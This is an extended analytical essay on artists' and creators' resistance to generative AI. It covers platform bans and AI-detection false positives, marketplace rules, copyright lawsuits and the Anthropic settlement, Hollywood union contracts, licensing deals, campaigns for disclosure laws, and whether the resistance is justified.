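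Loshin (2007) found a similar system among magicians. They should credit a trick's inventor and get permission before performing an unpublished trick. Above all, they should not explain secrets to the public. Magicians shun those who do, as they did the masked performer who revealed famous tricks on American television in the late 1990s. But they exchange secrets among themselves through clubs, lectures and specialist books.

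The fan artists' ban on tracing, which one of the queer artists compared to scraping, works much like the chefs' rule against exact copying. It protects people who could not afford a lawsuit and leaves them free to learn from each other.

The comparison fails when the copier is an AI company. A chef who steals a recipe will need a colleague's help one day, but an AI company doesn't need illustrators to answer its questions or admit it to their clubs. Chefs can also usually tell who copied a dish, whereas illustrators can't find out which pictures a company used unless it tells them, which makes a rule against copying hard to enforce.

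Diners can enjoy a sauce without learning how to make it, and an audience can watch a trick without seeing how it works. An image model, however, learns from the finished picture, so keeping techniques secret as magicians do would do little to prevent style mimicry if an artist still posts her portfolio.

Trade rules might still affect how artists teach each other. If illustrators became more guarded, the chefs' example suggests they would keep sharing, but move their lessons into classes, private chat groups and friendships. This would mostly hurt self-taught beginners who have nobody to invite them in, since many established professionals already belong to such groups, which is how researchers reached them for surveys.

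## Bans, accusations and proof of human work

Artists now often shun colleagues who use generative AI, much as chefs and magicians shun those who break the rules of their trade. Websites, conventions and shops have also written formal bans. Whoever enforces these rules has to decide which work counts as AI-made, often with little evidence.

### ArtStation's protest and its new default

In early December 2022, AI images began appearing on the front page of ArtStation, where film and game studios recruit artists. Dan Eder, a senior character artist on the game MultiVersus, called it "beyond disrespectful" to show them beside human work, according to Game World Observer. Eder did not hate the technology and thought artists could use it ethically for mood boards and references, but he objected to people putting unchanged output in a portfolio and claiming it as their own.

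Artnet News (2022) reported that users uploaded the protest image thousands of times within a week, but their demands differed. 80 Level, a news outlet for game artists, quoted art lead Jon Neimeister, who wanted proper tags and filters, and a storyboard artist who wanted AI images off the site entirely.

Epic Games, which owned ArtStation at the time, responded with a NoAI tag that asks AI companies not to train on a picture, but artists had to switch it on themselves. ArtStation's *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022) explained that leaving the tag off neither allowed nor forbade training, which would be governed by copyright law. The company did not want to become "a gatekeeper" whose terms stifled AI research. DeviantArt had made its own tag the default a month earlier.

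ArtStation then began hiding protest posts. Carter (2022), in *ArtStation is hiding anti-AI artwork images on its platform*, reported that the company said the posts broke its terms of service but did not say which term, though its rule against spam is the most likely. Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, defended the NoAI setting, arguing that locking AI out by default would prohibit uses that copyright law might permit. He denied that Epic had a financial stake in any AI developer. In February 2023 ArtStation let users hide AI work from its galleries and search results.

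On 10 August 2026, Epic Games announced that it had sold ArtStation to KitBash, which sells 3D models and materials to artists and studios. In *KitBash Acquires ArtStation and Sketchfab*, Epic said it wanted to focus on its game engine, Fortnite and its online store. About three weeks later, ArtStation turned on NoAI for all new and existing uploads, though artists who want to allow training can turn it off. The site also began working with Cloudflare to block AI crawlers. Plunkett found that artists' reactions ranged from "finally" to "fine, but it's too late", since scrapers had already had years to copy the site.

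The protesters deserve some credit for the change, since ArtStation cited user complaints as its reason and many artists had asked for this default. But Epic kept the old default for more than three and a half years, and the new one arrived within a month of the sale. KitBash sells to artists, so it has a commercial reason to please them. Neimeister had warned in 2022 that if AI art flooded the site, art directors and artists would leave for a new one, and by 2026 Cara was competing for them.

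KitBash has also not banned AI art. One artist asked on X why not ("Is it for numbers? Subscriptions?"), and Creative Bloq noted that ArtStation replied without answering the question. The company says people use AI in too many ways for one simple rule. That is a real difficulty, but the company would also lose uploads and perhaps subscribers if it banned AI art, whereas it loses very little by changing a default. The artists seem to have won the part of their demands that was easiest for the owner to grant.

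### Comic-Con's art show

San Diego Comic-Con, the best-known American comics convention, runs an art show where 116 artists sold more than 800 pieces in 2025. That year's rules allowed AI work if it was labeled and not for sale (Comic-Con, 2025). If the prompt asked for a particular artist's style, the description had to name the artist.

In January 2026 the concept artist Tiana Oreglia noticed Comic-Con's rule on AI art and wrote to the organisers, and the artist Karla Ortiz condemned it on Bluesky. Within a day Comic-Con had changed the rule, according to 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback*. The show now bans anything AI has created "either partially or wholly", and its coordinator alone decides doubtful cases. Taken literally, the new rule excludes a painting if the artist used Photoshop to generate a corner of the sky. It doesn't mention painters who only looked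 at AI images for ideas, so the coordinator would have to decide.

The ban did not remove any art, because nobody had entered AI work. Glen Wooten, who runs the show, explained in emails quoted by Comics Beat (2026) that he had wanted a ban from the start, but the old rule was a compromise with his superiors. He had hoped that people would not bother to enter work they could not sell. The outcry led to the ban, which applies only to the art show, not to the rest of the convention.

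Other conventions ban AI work from their sales tables. At Dragon Con in September 2025, organisers called the police to escort a vendor off the premises. Enforcement elsewhere seems patchy. Oreglia saw generated art in the dealers' hall at Fan Expo San Francisco, but none in the area for individual artists.

### Bandcamp, Tidal and wrongly flagged musicians

On 13 January 2026, Bandcamp, where musicians sell music directly to fans, announced a ban on music "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI" and on any use of AI to impersonate other artists or styles. Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026) interprets the ban as leaving room for musicians who use AI within a larger creative process. The rule concerns sound, so AI cover art does not seem to break it.

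Bandcamp asks users to report music they suspect is AI-generated and reserves the right to remove it on suspicion alone. The law firm CMS, in *AI-Generated Music* (2026), doubts that manual reports will work well, because listeners are bad at recognising AI tracks. Tom Shear, who records as Assemblage 23 and welcomed the ban, thinks Bandcamp also uses detection software. He expects mistakes to be extremely rare and easy for a person to correct.

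The early cases suggest that mistakes are not easy to correct. Side-Line's *After Bandcamp's 'No AI' ban* (2026) collected about ten reports of deleted or hidden pages. Most are based on the musician's own account, and some don't establish that AI was the reason.

The best-documented case is Moonvampire, a goth act from Kazakhstan. A Reddit user reported it to Bandcamp, citing its rapid releases and other users' suspicions, and Bandcamp replied that it had reviewed the music and removed it for breaking its terms. The musician denied ever using AI in music and said the songs combined their own vocals with beats bought online. Screenshots offered as proof did not convince critics, because imported audio files could be AI-generated. Musicians who buy beats may be unable to prove that their music contains no AI, or even be sure of it, because they don't know how the seller made the beats.

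Some people who were open about using AI also lost out. One user quoted by VICE had labelled their music as AI-generated and wanted Bandcamp to require transparency instead of banning AI music. A label owner told Side-Line that he had shelved several albums made largely with AI, though he thought some were as good as his usual releases. He feared that the argument about cheating would damage every musician on the label.

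In November 2026 the streaming service Tidal announced a much larger ban. Resnikoff (2026) reports in *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* that the service will delete roughly 27 million tracks and block uploads made wholly by AI. Listening to that many three-minute tracks would take about 150 years, so software must be making most of the decisions. Even a very accurate detector makes many mistakes at this scale. If a service had 100 million human recordings and its detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would delete 100,000 of them.

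Distributors, the companies that deliver songs to streaming services, also flag or remove musicians' work. TuneCore flagged a song by the dancehall veteran Papa Michigan as AI, and he responded by posting footage of the studio and the musicians who had played on it, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *AI false positive becoming more common in music* (2026). Another distributor, DistroKid, removed many tracks while facing a copyright lawsuit from Universal Music Group, including some by artists who say they did nothing wrong (Houghton, 2026, *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit*). A distributor facing such a lawsuit risks more by leaving up a track that infringes copyright than by removing an innocent musician's track.

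Detection software gives an estimate, such as "93% human", but King (2026) warns in *Human Enough?* that platforms can treat it as a verdict. Boisvert (2026) says in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* that the tools do more harm than good. That claim is hard to judge without knowing how many AI tracks the tools catch for each human musician they wrongly flag.

### Marketplace rules

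Digital artists also sell ready-made 3D models, textures and tools to each other and to studios. In *Cubebrush bans AI content from its online marketplace*, Thacker (2025) compared the main shops' rules in May 2025.

| Marketplace | AI-made products | Training on sellers' work |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped Normals | Banned, even if free | Not stated |
| Cubebrush | Must carry a label, which hides them | Not stated |
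| Fab and ArtStation Marketplace | Allowed with a "CreatedWithAI" tag | The shops do not license it |
| TurboSquid | Banned | Licensed unless the seller opts out |
| CGTrader | Not expressly banned, but sellers must guarantee that work is their own | Licensed unless the seller opts out |

A shop can ban AI products without siding with artists. TurboSquid refused to sell AI-generated 3D models, but it licensed its sellers' work for AI training and was about to launch its own generator.

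Cubebrush technically allows AI products, but it hides those labelled as AI from search results and from the seller's own shop page, so buyers can reach them only through a direct link. This gives sellers a strong reason to lie, so the site deletes mislabelled products and permanently bans shops that keep mislabelling them. These penalties work only if its staff can tell which products are AI-made.

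### An AI residency in Calgary

In early 2026 the Calgary Public Library in Canada advertised a residency for an artist who would use AI "ethically as a collaborative partner". Local artists called it a slap in the face, and nearly 3,000 people signed a petition to halt the programme until the library had consulted them. The mayor, whose city provides over 80% of the library's funding, called the residency a "terrible idea". The library held a public discussion and went ahead.

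The writer Nick Heer visited the chosen artist, Paul Freeman, in August and described his work in *The Work of Art in the Age of Infinite Production* (2026). In the 1990s Freeman made collages on a photocopier, divided them into a grid and enlarged each part repeatedly until the picture filled a wall. He liked the strange marks the machine added. At the library he was enlarging a surreal picture of insects in much the same way, with an image generator filling in the detail. Heer thought it was clearly by the same mind as Freeman's earlier work.

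Freeman's case is a good test of what people object to. The complaint that AI users contribute no effort or ideas of their own doesn't apply to him, but the complaint about consent does, assuming that his generator, like most, learned from scraped pictures. Audience members at the library's discussion repeatedly asked about consent. Heer admired the work but considers it reasonable to object loudly on those grounds. May (2026), in *Everyone in this AI art row has a point*, reports that a Belfast gallery's decision to show AI art also divided creatives.

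### Blacklists and recorded proof

Many sanctions are informal. One scientific illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that getting caught with AI art is "a death sentence" for an illustrator in any serious field, because art directors blacklist people immediately. An illustrator who works in publishing said publishing clients strongly enforced their opposition to AI, while advertising clients enforced theirs less. Some artists benefit. One illustrator's clients chose her partly because she doesn't use AI, and another said the spread of AI art had brought in more customers.

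Some employers instead pressure workers to use AI. One respondent's former boss told staff that they needed to embrace AI if they wanted a future in the company. Someone who works for such a company and also freelances in publishing could therefore risk their job by refusing AI and their freelance work by using it.

These are individual comments, and the researchers did not ask art directors for their side. The comments show that some artists fear blacklisting, but not how often blacklisting happens.

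Artists who never use AI also worry about being accused of using it. The digital artist who records the making of most pieces had seen people falsely accuse others. Another felt that people online look at art more to work out whether AI made it than to enjoy it. Foley (2026) reports that game developers also complain about players who call their work "AI slop" without evidence.

Demands for proof of human work can make artists reveal more of their process instead of hoarding knowledge. Papa Michigan showed the public his studio, and Moonvampire's defence described where the beats came from and who mixed the vocals.

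Proving that a work is human-made also conflicts with protecting it from scrapers. An artist who posts only small, finished pictures gives AI companies less to copy but has less to show people who suspect the work is AI-generated. Older work is especially hard to prove, because an artist who didn't record the process at the time can't do so later.

### Who gains from a ban and who pays for mistakes

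Buyers gain most from a ban when they care who made the work and cannot tell for themselves. Bandcamp says it wants fans to trust that humans made the music they find there. Human artists gain most where AI work draws viewers away from them, as on Pixiv. They probably gain less on streaming services, where AI tracks account for very little listening.

A wrongly accused musician, by contrast, can lose a whole catalogue and the income from it, so suspicion alone is a poor reason to delete someone's music. Side-Line argues for clear standards of evidence and a visible appeals process. Comic-Con can manage with one judge because its show is small enough for that person to ask artists about their pictures or look at their sketches. Tidal can't do this for 27 million tracks, but it could for the far smaller number of musicians who appeal.

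People who hide their AI use also suffer for it. Novices who conceal their experiments miss criticism that would help them improve, and some employees have to use tools that could ruin their reputation elsewhere. It is harder to sympathise with someone who sells generated pictures as hand-painted. But if an illustrator expects the same blacklisting for testing colours with AI as for generating the whole picture, she has good reason to hide the colour tests, and buyers learn less about how she works. Following Eder's distinction between using AI for references and passing off its output as your own would punish the deception that matters most to buyers and give people less reason to hide other uses.

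## Lawsuits, union contracts and campaigns for new law

Websites that ban AI art can't make developers pay the artists whose pictures they copied, so creators have gone to court, bargained through unions and lobbied governments. By December 2026, American book authors had won a share of a $1.5 billion settlement, and Hollywood's writers and actors had won contract terms on AI. The illustrators who sued image-generator companies in January 2023 were still waiting for a ruling on whether training on their work was legal.

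### Fair use and the European exception

American judges deciding whether unlicensed copying is fair use consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the copier took and the effect on the market for the original. *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, says the critical question is whether models promote new expression or substitute for the works they trained on.

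The first rulings differ. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises three. In the authors' case against Anthropic, the judge found that training was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not. In a similar case against Meta, another judge thought that training would usually not be fair use, but ruled for Meta because the authors' lawyers had argued their case poorly. In the third, a judge ruled against Ross, a startup that had copied material from the legal database Westlaw to build a competing search tool. An appeals court has since also ruled against Ross, but stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

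The judge in the Meta case worried that generated books could flood the market and make it harder for authors to sell theirs. If other judges accept that argument, evidence of displacement will matter in court. The Pixiv and stock-image studies measured this kind of harm, but for pictures, not books.

The next big decision will probably come from New York, where the Authors Guild, The New York Times and others are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule on fair use without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. The companies argue that models learn from works without reproducing them, while the publishers argue that this is unlicensed copying to make competing products (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

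The European Union's opt-out rule comes from a 2019 directive on text and data mining (automated analysis). Anyone with lawful access to a work may mine it unless the owner objects, and for work published online the objection must be machine-readable. Research institutions may mine works for scientific research even if the owner objects. Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research.

### The illustrators' case

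The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the artists Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz brought the first suit against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt. By January 2026 the case had eight named plaintiffs, including Greg Rutkowski and Cara's founder, Jingna Zhang, according to the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026). The plaintiffs had also added a fourth defendant, Runway, which helped develop Stable Diffusion.

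Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI* lists the claims in the original complaint as copyright infringement, misuse of the artists' identities, unfair competition and breach of DeviantArt's privacy policies. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed all the claims against Midjourney and DeviantArt but let the artists rewrite them. He also dismissed Ortiz's and McKernan's copyright claims because they had not registered their work with the US Copyright Office, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt*. Only Andersen's claim that Stability AI had infringed her copyright by training on her work went ahead.

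Copyright registration is a serious obstacle for illustrators. A publisher can register a novel once, but an artist who posts a new drawing every week has to keep filing forms and paying fees, and many artists never register their work.

The artists did better with their second attempt. In August 2024 Orrick allowed copyright claims against all four companies to proceed, along with claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. The Lanham Act claims, which come closest to challenging style mimicry, rely partly on a list of thousands of artists' names that Midjourney's chief executive had shared as styles its generator could produce. The artists argue that sharing the list falsely implied their endorsement.

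Orrick has still not decided whether the training was fair use. In September 2026 he granted the artists' request for more time, despite Stability AI's opposition, and set a hearing for 29 September 2027 (PayAuthors, *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing*, 2026). At the hearing he will consider whether he can decide the case without a trial, and whether the plaintiffs can represent other artists. If they can't, a victory would directly benefit only the artists named in the suit. There is no trial date. By the time of the hearing, the case will be more than four and a half years old, and the image generators will have changed several times.

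Artists who sue on their own also face difficulties. A Los Angeles 3D artist accused Meta of stripping copyright information from art used to train its AI. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed the case but gave the artist a chance to fix its problems.

### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on their books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. But he found that Anthropic had violated authors' rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a central library, whether or not it used them for training.

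That left the piracy for a trial, which was due to begin in December 2025, with potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files. Alsup's successor, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), she rejected complaints that the sum was too small, finding that they did not realistically assess the risks of a trial.

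Anthropic was paying for how it got the books, although campaigners sometimes cite the settlement as proof that AI companies must pay to train on them. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that bought one copy of each book would owe nothing more. Anthropic's lawyer also overstated the position by telling Reuters that the fair use ruling "remains the law today". Other judges don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling, and the judge in the Meta case was much more sceptical. According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026), courts had still not settled the question by 5 November 2026.

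The settlement covered 482,460 titles, a small part of the 7 million files. Some of the other files were duplicates, but the settlement also excluded books whose copyright had not been registered in time, which angered many authors. Illustrators got nothing for their cover art, since the case concerned text.

### How authors and publishers divide the money

Writers receive less than the gross settlement figure. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) gives the amounts, based on calculations by the novelist Courtney Milan.

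| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | $101,561,111 |
| Legal expenses and administration | $20,855,197 |
| Awards to the three lead plaintiffs | $45,000 |
| Left for rightsholders | $1,377,538,692 |
| Per work, with claims for 440,490 works | about $3,127 |

The lawyers had asked for $187.5 million. Claims covered 91.3% of the eligible works, whereas in a typical class action fewer than 10% of eligible people file a claim.

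If a trade book is still under contract, the default is for its author and publisher to take half each, or about $1,564. Authors who published their own books, or who have got their rights back, keep everything. Many authors resent the equal split because they wrote the books. Publishers also collect on far more books. Writer Beware estimated that Bloomsbury's 14,087 titles on the list would bring it about $21 million. That is an upper estimate, since Bloomsbury gets no share of titles whose rights have returned to the author.

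In September 2026, when authors could first see other parties' claims, many found that publishers had claimed too much. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) lists publishers that had claimed a share of books they no longer controlled, or all of the money for books still in print. One author found 16 such claims. Many of these were probably mistakes. The head of Kensington Publishing blamed a misunderstanding about a bulk form, and HarperCollins corrected its claims within days. Several literary agencies appeared as claimants although they had not filed claims and were not entitled to any money.

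The dispute over educational books is harder to attribute to error. The 50/50 default doesn't apply to them, and authors reported that Wiley and Pearson were claiming between 75% and 90%. One author of "For Dummies" guides said Wiley had classed the guides as educational. The author objected that the settlement defines educational books as those sold through educational and professional markets, while the guides are sold in ordinary bookshops. If the two sides can't agree, a court-appointed official will decide.

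*Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first payments, of $2,203.56 a work, went out in the week of 23 November. That is about 70% of the total, and the rest will follow once Anthropic has paid its last instalment into the fund. Payments for books still in dispute are delayed. An author with one undisputed trade book would have received about half of the first payment so far, or $1,100. The money is welcome, but it is a one-off and won't replace the income from a career.

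Some authors and publishers opted out and are suing Anthropic separately. In October 2026 more than 200 plaintiffs brought group actions against Meta over pirated books, after the company ClaimsHero recruited authors with talk of awards of up to $150,000 a work. Victoria Strauss, who runs Writer Beware, thinks awards that large are extremely unlikely and notes that ClaimsHero and its law firms would keep 35% of any award, plus expenses.

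### The film studios against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. Graphic Policy's *Court Suggests Disney v. Midjourney Go to Mediation* (2025) reports that the court combined the cases in November and asked the companies to try to settle.

The studios have an advantage over most illustrators because copyright protects characters as well as films, and anyone can recognise Superman or Bugs Bunny in a generated picture. A landscape painter whose style appears in a Midjourney picture may have no protected character to point to.

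Midjourney argues that training is fair use and that the studios are hypocrites. According to The Express Tribune, it claimed that many dozens of its subscribers had email addresses linked to Disney and Universal, and it accused the studios of wanting to "have it both ways". *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that the company demands that the studios disclose how they use AI internally. The studios' own use of AI shows that they are not opposing generators on behalf of the people who draw for them, though it doesn't make Midjourney's copying legal. Studios usually own what their employees draw, so damages would go to the studios.

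Midjourney also wants the judge to dismiss the claim that it is responsible for its users' infringement, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited the liability of internet providers. The studios reply that the ruling doesn't protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). By mid-October the court had not ruled on Midjourney's request or on fair use.

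In September 2026 a magistrate judge approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to give the studios a complete copy of the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) adds that a named person must swear that nothing is missing. Only the studios' lawyers and experts receive the data, so an illustrator still can't check whether her own pictures are in it.

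### Rulings in London and Munich

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in 2023. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not prove that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's main remaining copyright claim, that Stable Diffusion was itself an illegal copy of Getty's pictures. The judge reasoned that the model did not store them.

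Getty won a small part of the case because some early versions of the model had produced pictures with Getty's watermarks. The court held Stability AI liable for this trademark infringement and did not let it pass the blame to users (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). This part of the ruling is little help to photographers without a well-known watermark. The ruling left open whether training such a model in Britain would be legal.

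Getty has also sued in California, over more than 12 million photographs. Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reports that a judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss most of that case. Getty sells its own generator, trained on licensed pictures, and shares some of the revenue with its photographers, so it is not an opponent of generative AI either.

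A week after the London ruling, a Munich court reached a different conclusion in a case about song lyrics. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT could reproduce. The court found that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as copying. It also held that the mining exception did not apply, because the exception covers copying works to analyse them, not keeping them inside a model.

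The cases had different evidence. ChatGPT could repeat the lyrics almost word for word, while an image generator rarely reproduces a particular photograph. Lyricists therefore seem better placed than illustrators, even in the same courtroom. In an American case over lyrics that music publishers brought against Anthropic, the judge called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" at an October 2026 hearing, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

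### What Hollywood's unions won

American film and television writers went on strike in 2023, followed by the actors, who stayed out for 118 days. Pay from streaming was a central issue in both strikes, but AI became one of the hardest to settle. The contracts that ended the strikes limit how far studios can replace people with AI, but allow some uses if studios get consent, pay for them or disclose them.

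| | Limits on replacement | Consent, pay and disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | AI output doesn't count as a script, so it can't reduce a writer's credit or fee. Studios can't require writers to use AI. | Studios must tell writers if material they hand over came from AI. |
| Actors | Studios can't use digital copies of extras to avoid hiring the minimum number. | Studios need consent to make and use a digital copy of an actor, and must pay for it. |

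Rewriting a script pays less than writing one, so a studio could have generated a bad script with AI and paid a writer the lower rate to fix it. The credit rule in the writers' contract prevents this by treating the writer as the first author, who gets the full fee. Writers may choose to use AI if the studio agrees.

The actors' contract has a similar rule on pay. If a studio uses a digital copy of an actor for scenes in the film she was hired for, it must pay her for the days she would have worked and describe in advance how it intends to use the copy. The protection is weaker for synthetic performers, invented characters who don't resemble any particular actor. A studio that wants to use one in place of a human must notify the union and bargain over it, but the contract doesn't ban the practice or set a price.

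Some actors thought this was not enough. Their contract passed with 78% of the vote, compared with 99% for the writers' contract. A consent rule arguably does little for an unknown actor who will lose the part if she refuses. Limits on replacement don't depend on her bargaining power, so they matter more to people at the bottom of the profession.

Neither contract stopped studios from training AI on scripts and performances. The writers' union only reserved its right to argue that training on its members' work was illegal. Studios usually own the scripts, so writers had no guaranteed share of the proceeds if a studio licensed their work to a developer. Both contracts expired in 2026, and the unions negotiated new ones that year. Training and synthetic performers were the obvious issues still to be settled.

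Video game performers went on a separate strike in July 2024 and approved a contract a year later. The contract requires consent for digital copies and lets performers suspend that consent during a strike, so companies can't keep using their voices.

Few illustrators have union contracts. Most are freelancers, and American competition law treats freelancers as separate businesses, so they could be accused of price-fixing if they agreed on minimum fees. A freelancer who designs characters for a film may not have a union contract even if the studio's own animators do.

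### Licensing deals and who agrees to them

Many rights holders are suing some developers while selling to others. By 29 August 2026 there were 138 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026). The big record labels had sued two makers of music generators, Suno and Uncharted Labs (which makes Udio). One of the three label groups had settled with Suno, and two had settled with Uncharted Labs.

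In their settlements, Universal and Warner both agreed to work with Udio on new licensed services, and Warner made a similar deal with Suno. The labels now expect to earn money from technology they had described as mass infringement. This is reasonable for a company that wants to be paid for its large catalogue, but it doesn't help a session musician who objects that generated music will take their work.

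It also leaves open who gives permission. A label that owns a recording can often license it without asking the singer, depending on the contract. Warner promised that artists could choose whether their names, voices and likenesses appeared in new AI music. Consent to imitate a voice is separate from consent to train on a recording, though, and a singer might care about both. In June 2026 musicians demanded a right of consent in deals like these, addressing the labels as much as the AI companies.

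Book publishers have differed on whether to ask authors before licensing their work to AI companies. In 2024 HarperCollins asked authors whether it could license some of their nonfiction books to an AI company for three years, and they could decline. The license paid $5,000 a title, half of it to the author. That $2,500 was more than the default author's share of the Anthropic settlement. The same year, academics learned that the owner of Taylor & Francis had sold Microsoft access to its authors' work in a deal worth about $10 million in the first year. Many complained that nobody had asked them or let them opt out.

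The difference between these approaches matters more to a freelance illustrator than the total value of the deals, because she has a say only if her contract gives her one or the archive's owner decides to ask her.

### The statement against unlicensed training

The best-known petition comes from Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who ran Stability AI's audio team and resigned in 2023 because he disagreed with the company's view that training was fair use. His one-sentence statement, published in October 2024, calls unlicensed training a "major, unjust threat" to creators' livelihoods and says it must not be permitted. More than 10,000 people had signed at launch, including the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, the actor Julianne Moore and Thom Yorke of Radiohead, and tens of thousands have signed since.

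A count of signatures can't measure how common the opinion is, because people who disagree have no way to record that, and nobody knows how many saw the statement and ignored it. Under NORC's broad definition, more than 40 million American adults are artists or culture bearers, so even 100,000 signatures would equal less than 0.25% of that number. The surveys of consent are much better evidence of how widely creators share the view.

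Who signed is more informative than how many did. Ishiguro and Moore do not need the money, and they publicly put their reputations behind the claim, which is a stronger commitment than answering a survey. The signatories also included organisations that often fight each other, such as Universal Music Group and unions representing musicians and actors.

They could agree because the statement objects only to unlicensed training, without specifying who should grant the licence or receive the payment. A label could comply by licensing its whole catalogue without asking its musicians, and an AI company could comply by paying for every picture it used, even if it then put half the illustrators out of work. The statement calls for consent and payment, so limits on replacing artists would require a separate demand.

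### The British campaign for disclosure

In late 2024 the British government proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, a rule similar to the European Union's. Creators campaigned against the plan. Newton-Rex also organised an album of near-silent recordings credited to more than 1,000 musicians, and Paul McCartney, Elton John and hundreds of others signed an open letter.

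Their best chance was an amendment to a data bill already before Parliament. The film director Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed making developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Lords voted for versions of the amendment several times in early 2025, and each time the government used its majority in the House of Commons to remove it. The Lords gave way in June, and the bill became law without the amendment.

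The campaign won some concessions. The act required the government to publish an economic assessment and a report on AI and copyright within nine months, and ministers backed away from the opt-out plan they had called their preferred option. In October 2025, after lobbying by its own creative industries, Australia's government went further and ruled out a text and data mining exception. In both countries, creators had more success blocking changes they opposed than winning new rights.

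Disclosure would have helped individual artists most, because few of them could afford to go to court for a developer's training data, as Disney did.

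## Is the resistance an understandable reaction to displacement

People who call artists' resistance to generative AI understandable may mean that losing work to it explains the resistance. They may mean that artists do not deserve blame for it. Or they may mean that the artists' demands are right, and that companies and governments ought to meet them.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. An illustrator who loses her main client and then sends abuse to a teenager who posted an AI picture has a reason for her anger, but she still deserves blame for the abuse. An artist who trusts a protective tool that developers can defeat is wrong about the tool but not to blame for that. A demand that developers ask permission could be right even if no one had ever lost a commission to AI.

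Supporters who think the demands are right usually rely on four premises:

- Artists face real losses from generative AI.
- Developers built the tools on artists' work without asking.
- Withholding work, banning AI output and requiring licences are fair responses.
- These responses are effective.

The premises about loss and consent are enough to excuse anger. Anyone who recommends withholding, bans or licences needs the other two as well.

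### Real losses and the right to customers

American artists' average earnings had not visibly fallen by the end of 2024, but the average can hide losses among illustrators and photographers who sell online. Artists can also reasonably object to a credible threat before they lose income.

A harder objection is that artists have no grounds for complaint even though they are losing work, because nobody has a right to customers. Many portrait painters lost sitters to photographers in the nineteenth century, but the photographers did not wrong them. Likewise, an illustrator whose client switches to a cheaper illustrator has no complaint against either of them.

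This objection works against anyone who argues from loss alone. A society may still choose to help people whose trade collapses, as it helps other unemployed workers, but that justifies support and retraining, not banning the competitor. The complaint against AI developers therefore has to include how they got their advantage, since they built their models using artists' work, while photographers did not use painters' portraits to build cameras.

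### People learn from other artists too

An art student can study thousands of pictures online without asking permission, copy some for practice, and later sell work that draws heavily on them. If that is fair, people who object to AI training need to explain why it is unfair for a company to have software do the same.

Artists tolerate students for reasons that do not apply to generators. This is a better reply than saying, as some artists do, that software does not really learn. That claim turns the dispute into one about the meaning of a word. A student takes years to learn and can then make a few pictures a week. She usually becomes a colleague who credits her influences, buys other people's prints and teaches the next student. A generator learns from billions of pictures and can then serve millions of customers, while most of the people who made the pictures get nothing. Scale changes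 what people accept in other areas too. Anyone may notice which cars pass their window, but most people would want rules for a company that recorded every number plate in the country.

Many people had also set terms for the use of their work. Under a Creative Commons licence, a photographer can let anyone use a picture for free if they credit her, or if they share whatever they make from it on the same terms. Salvaggio, a long-standing advocate of these licences, objects that generators strip these conditions away. A developer can reply that the licences apply only where copyright requires permission, so a company whose training is fair use has broken none of them. That may settle the legal question, but the photographer still agreed to free use only on her conditions.

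Consent rules also seem unlikely to stop machines from borrowing an artist's style. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on about 9 million photographs after filtering out nearly all paintings, drawings and other art. For each of 17 artists, they then showed it between 9 and 50 of the artist's paintings. Volunteers preferred its imitations 76% of the time over those that Stable Diffusion made from the artist's name. That fell to 31.5% when Stable Diffusion also had an example of the style to follow, so earlier exposure to art does help.

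The experiment weakens one excuse for scraping, because developers evidently did not need hundreds of millions of artworks to build a generator that can paint. But a consent rule might not protect an artist's style, because anyone with a couple of dozen of her pictures could still use them to train a model to imitate it, even if the model's makers had never copied a painting.

### Who pays for bans, licences and guarded lessons

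An artist who stops posting work is only declining to give it away, but bans and licensing rules restrict other people, so they need a stronger justification.

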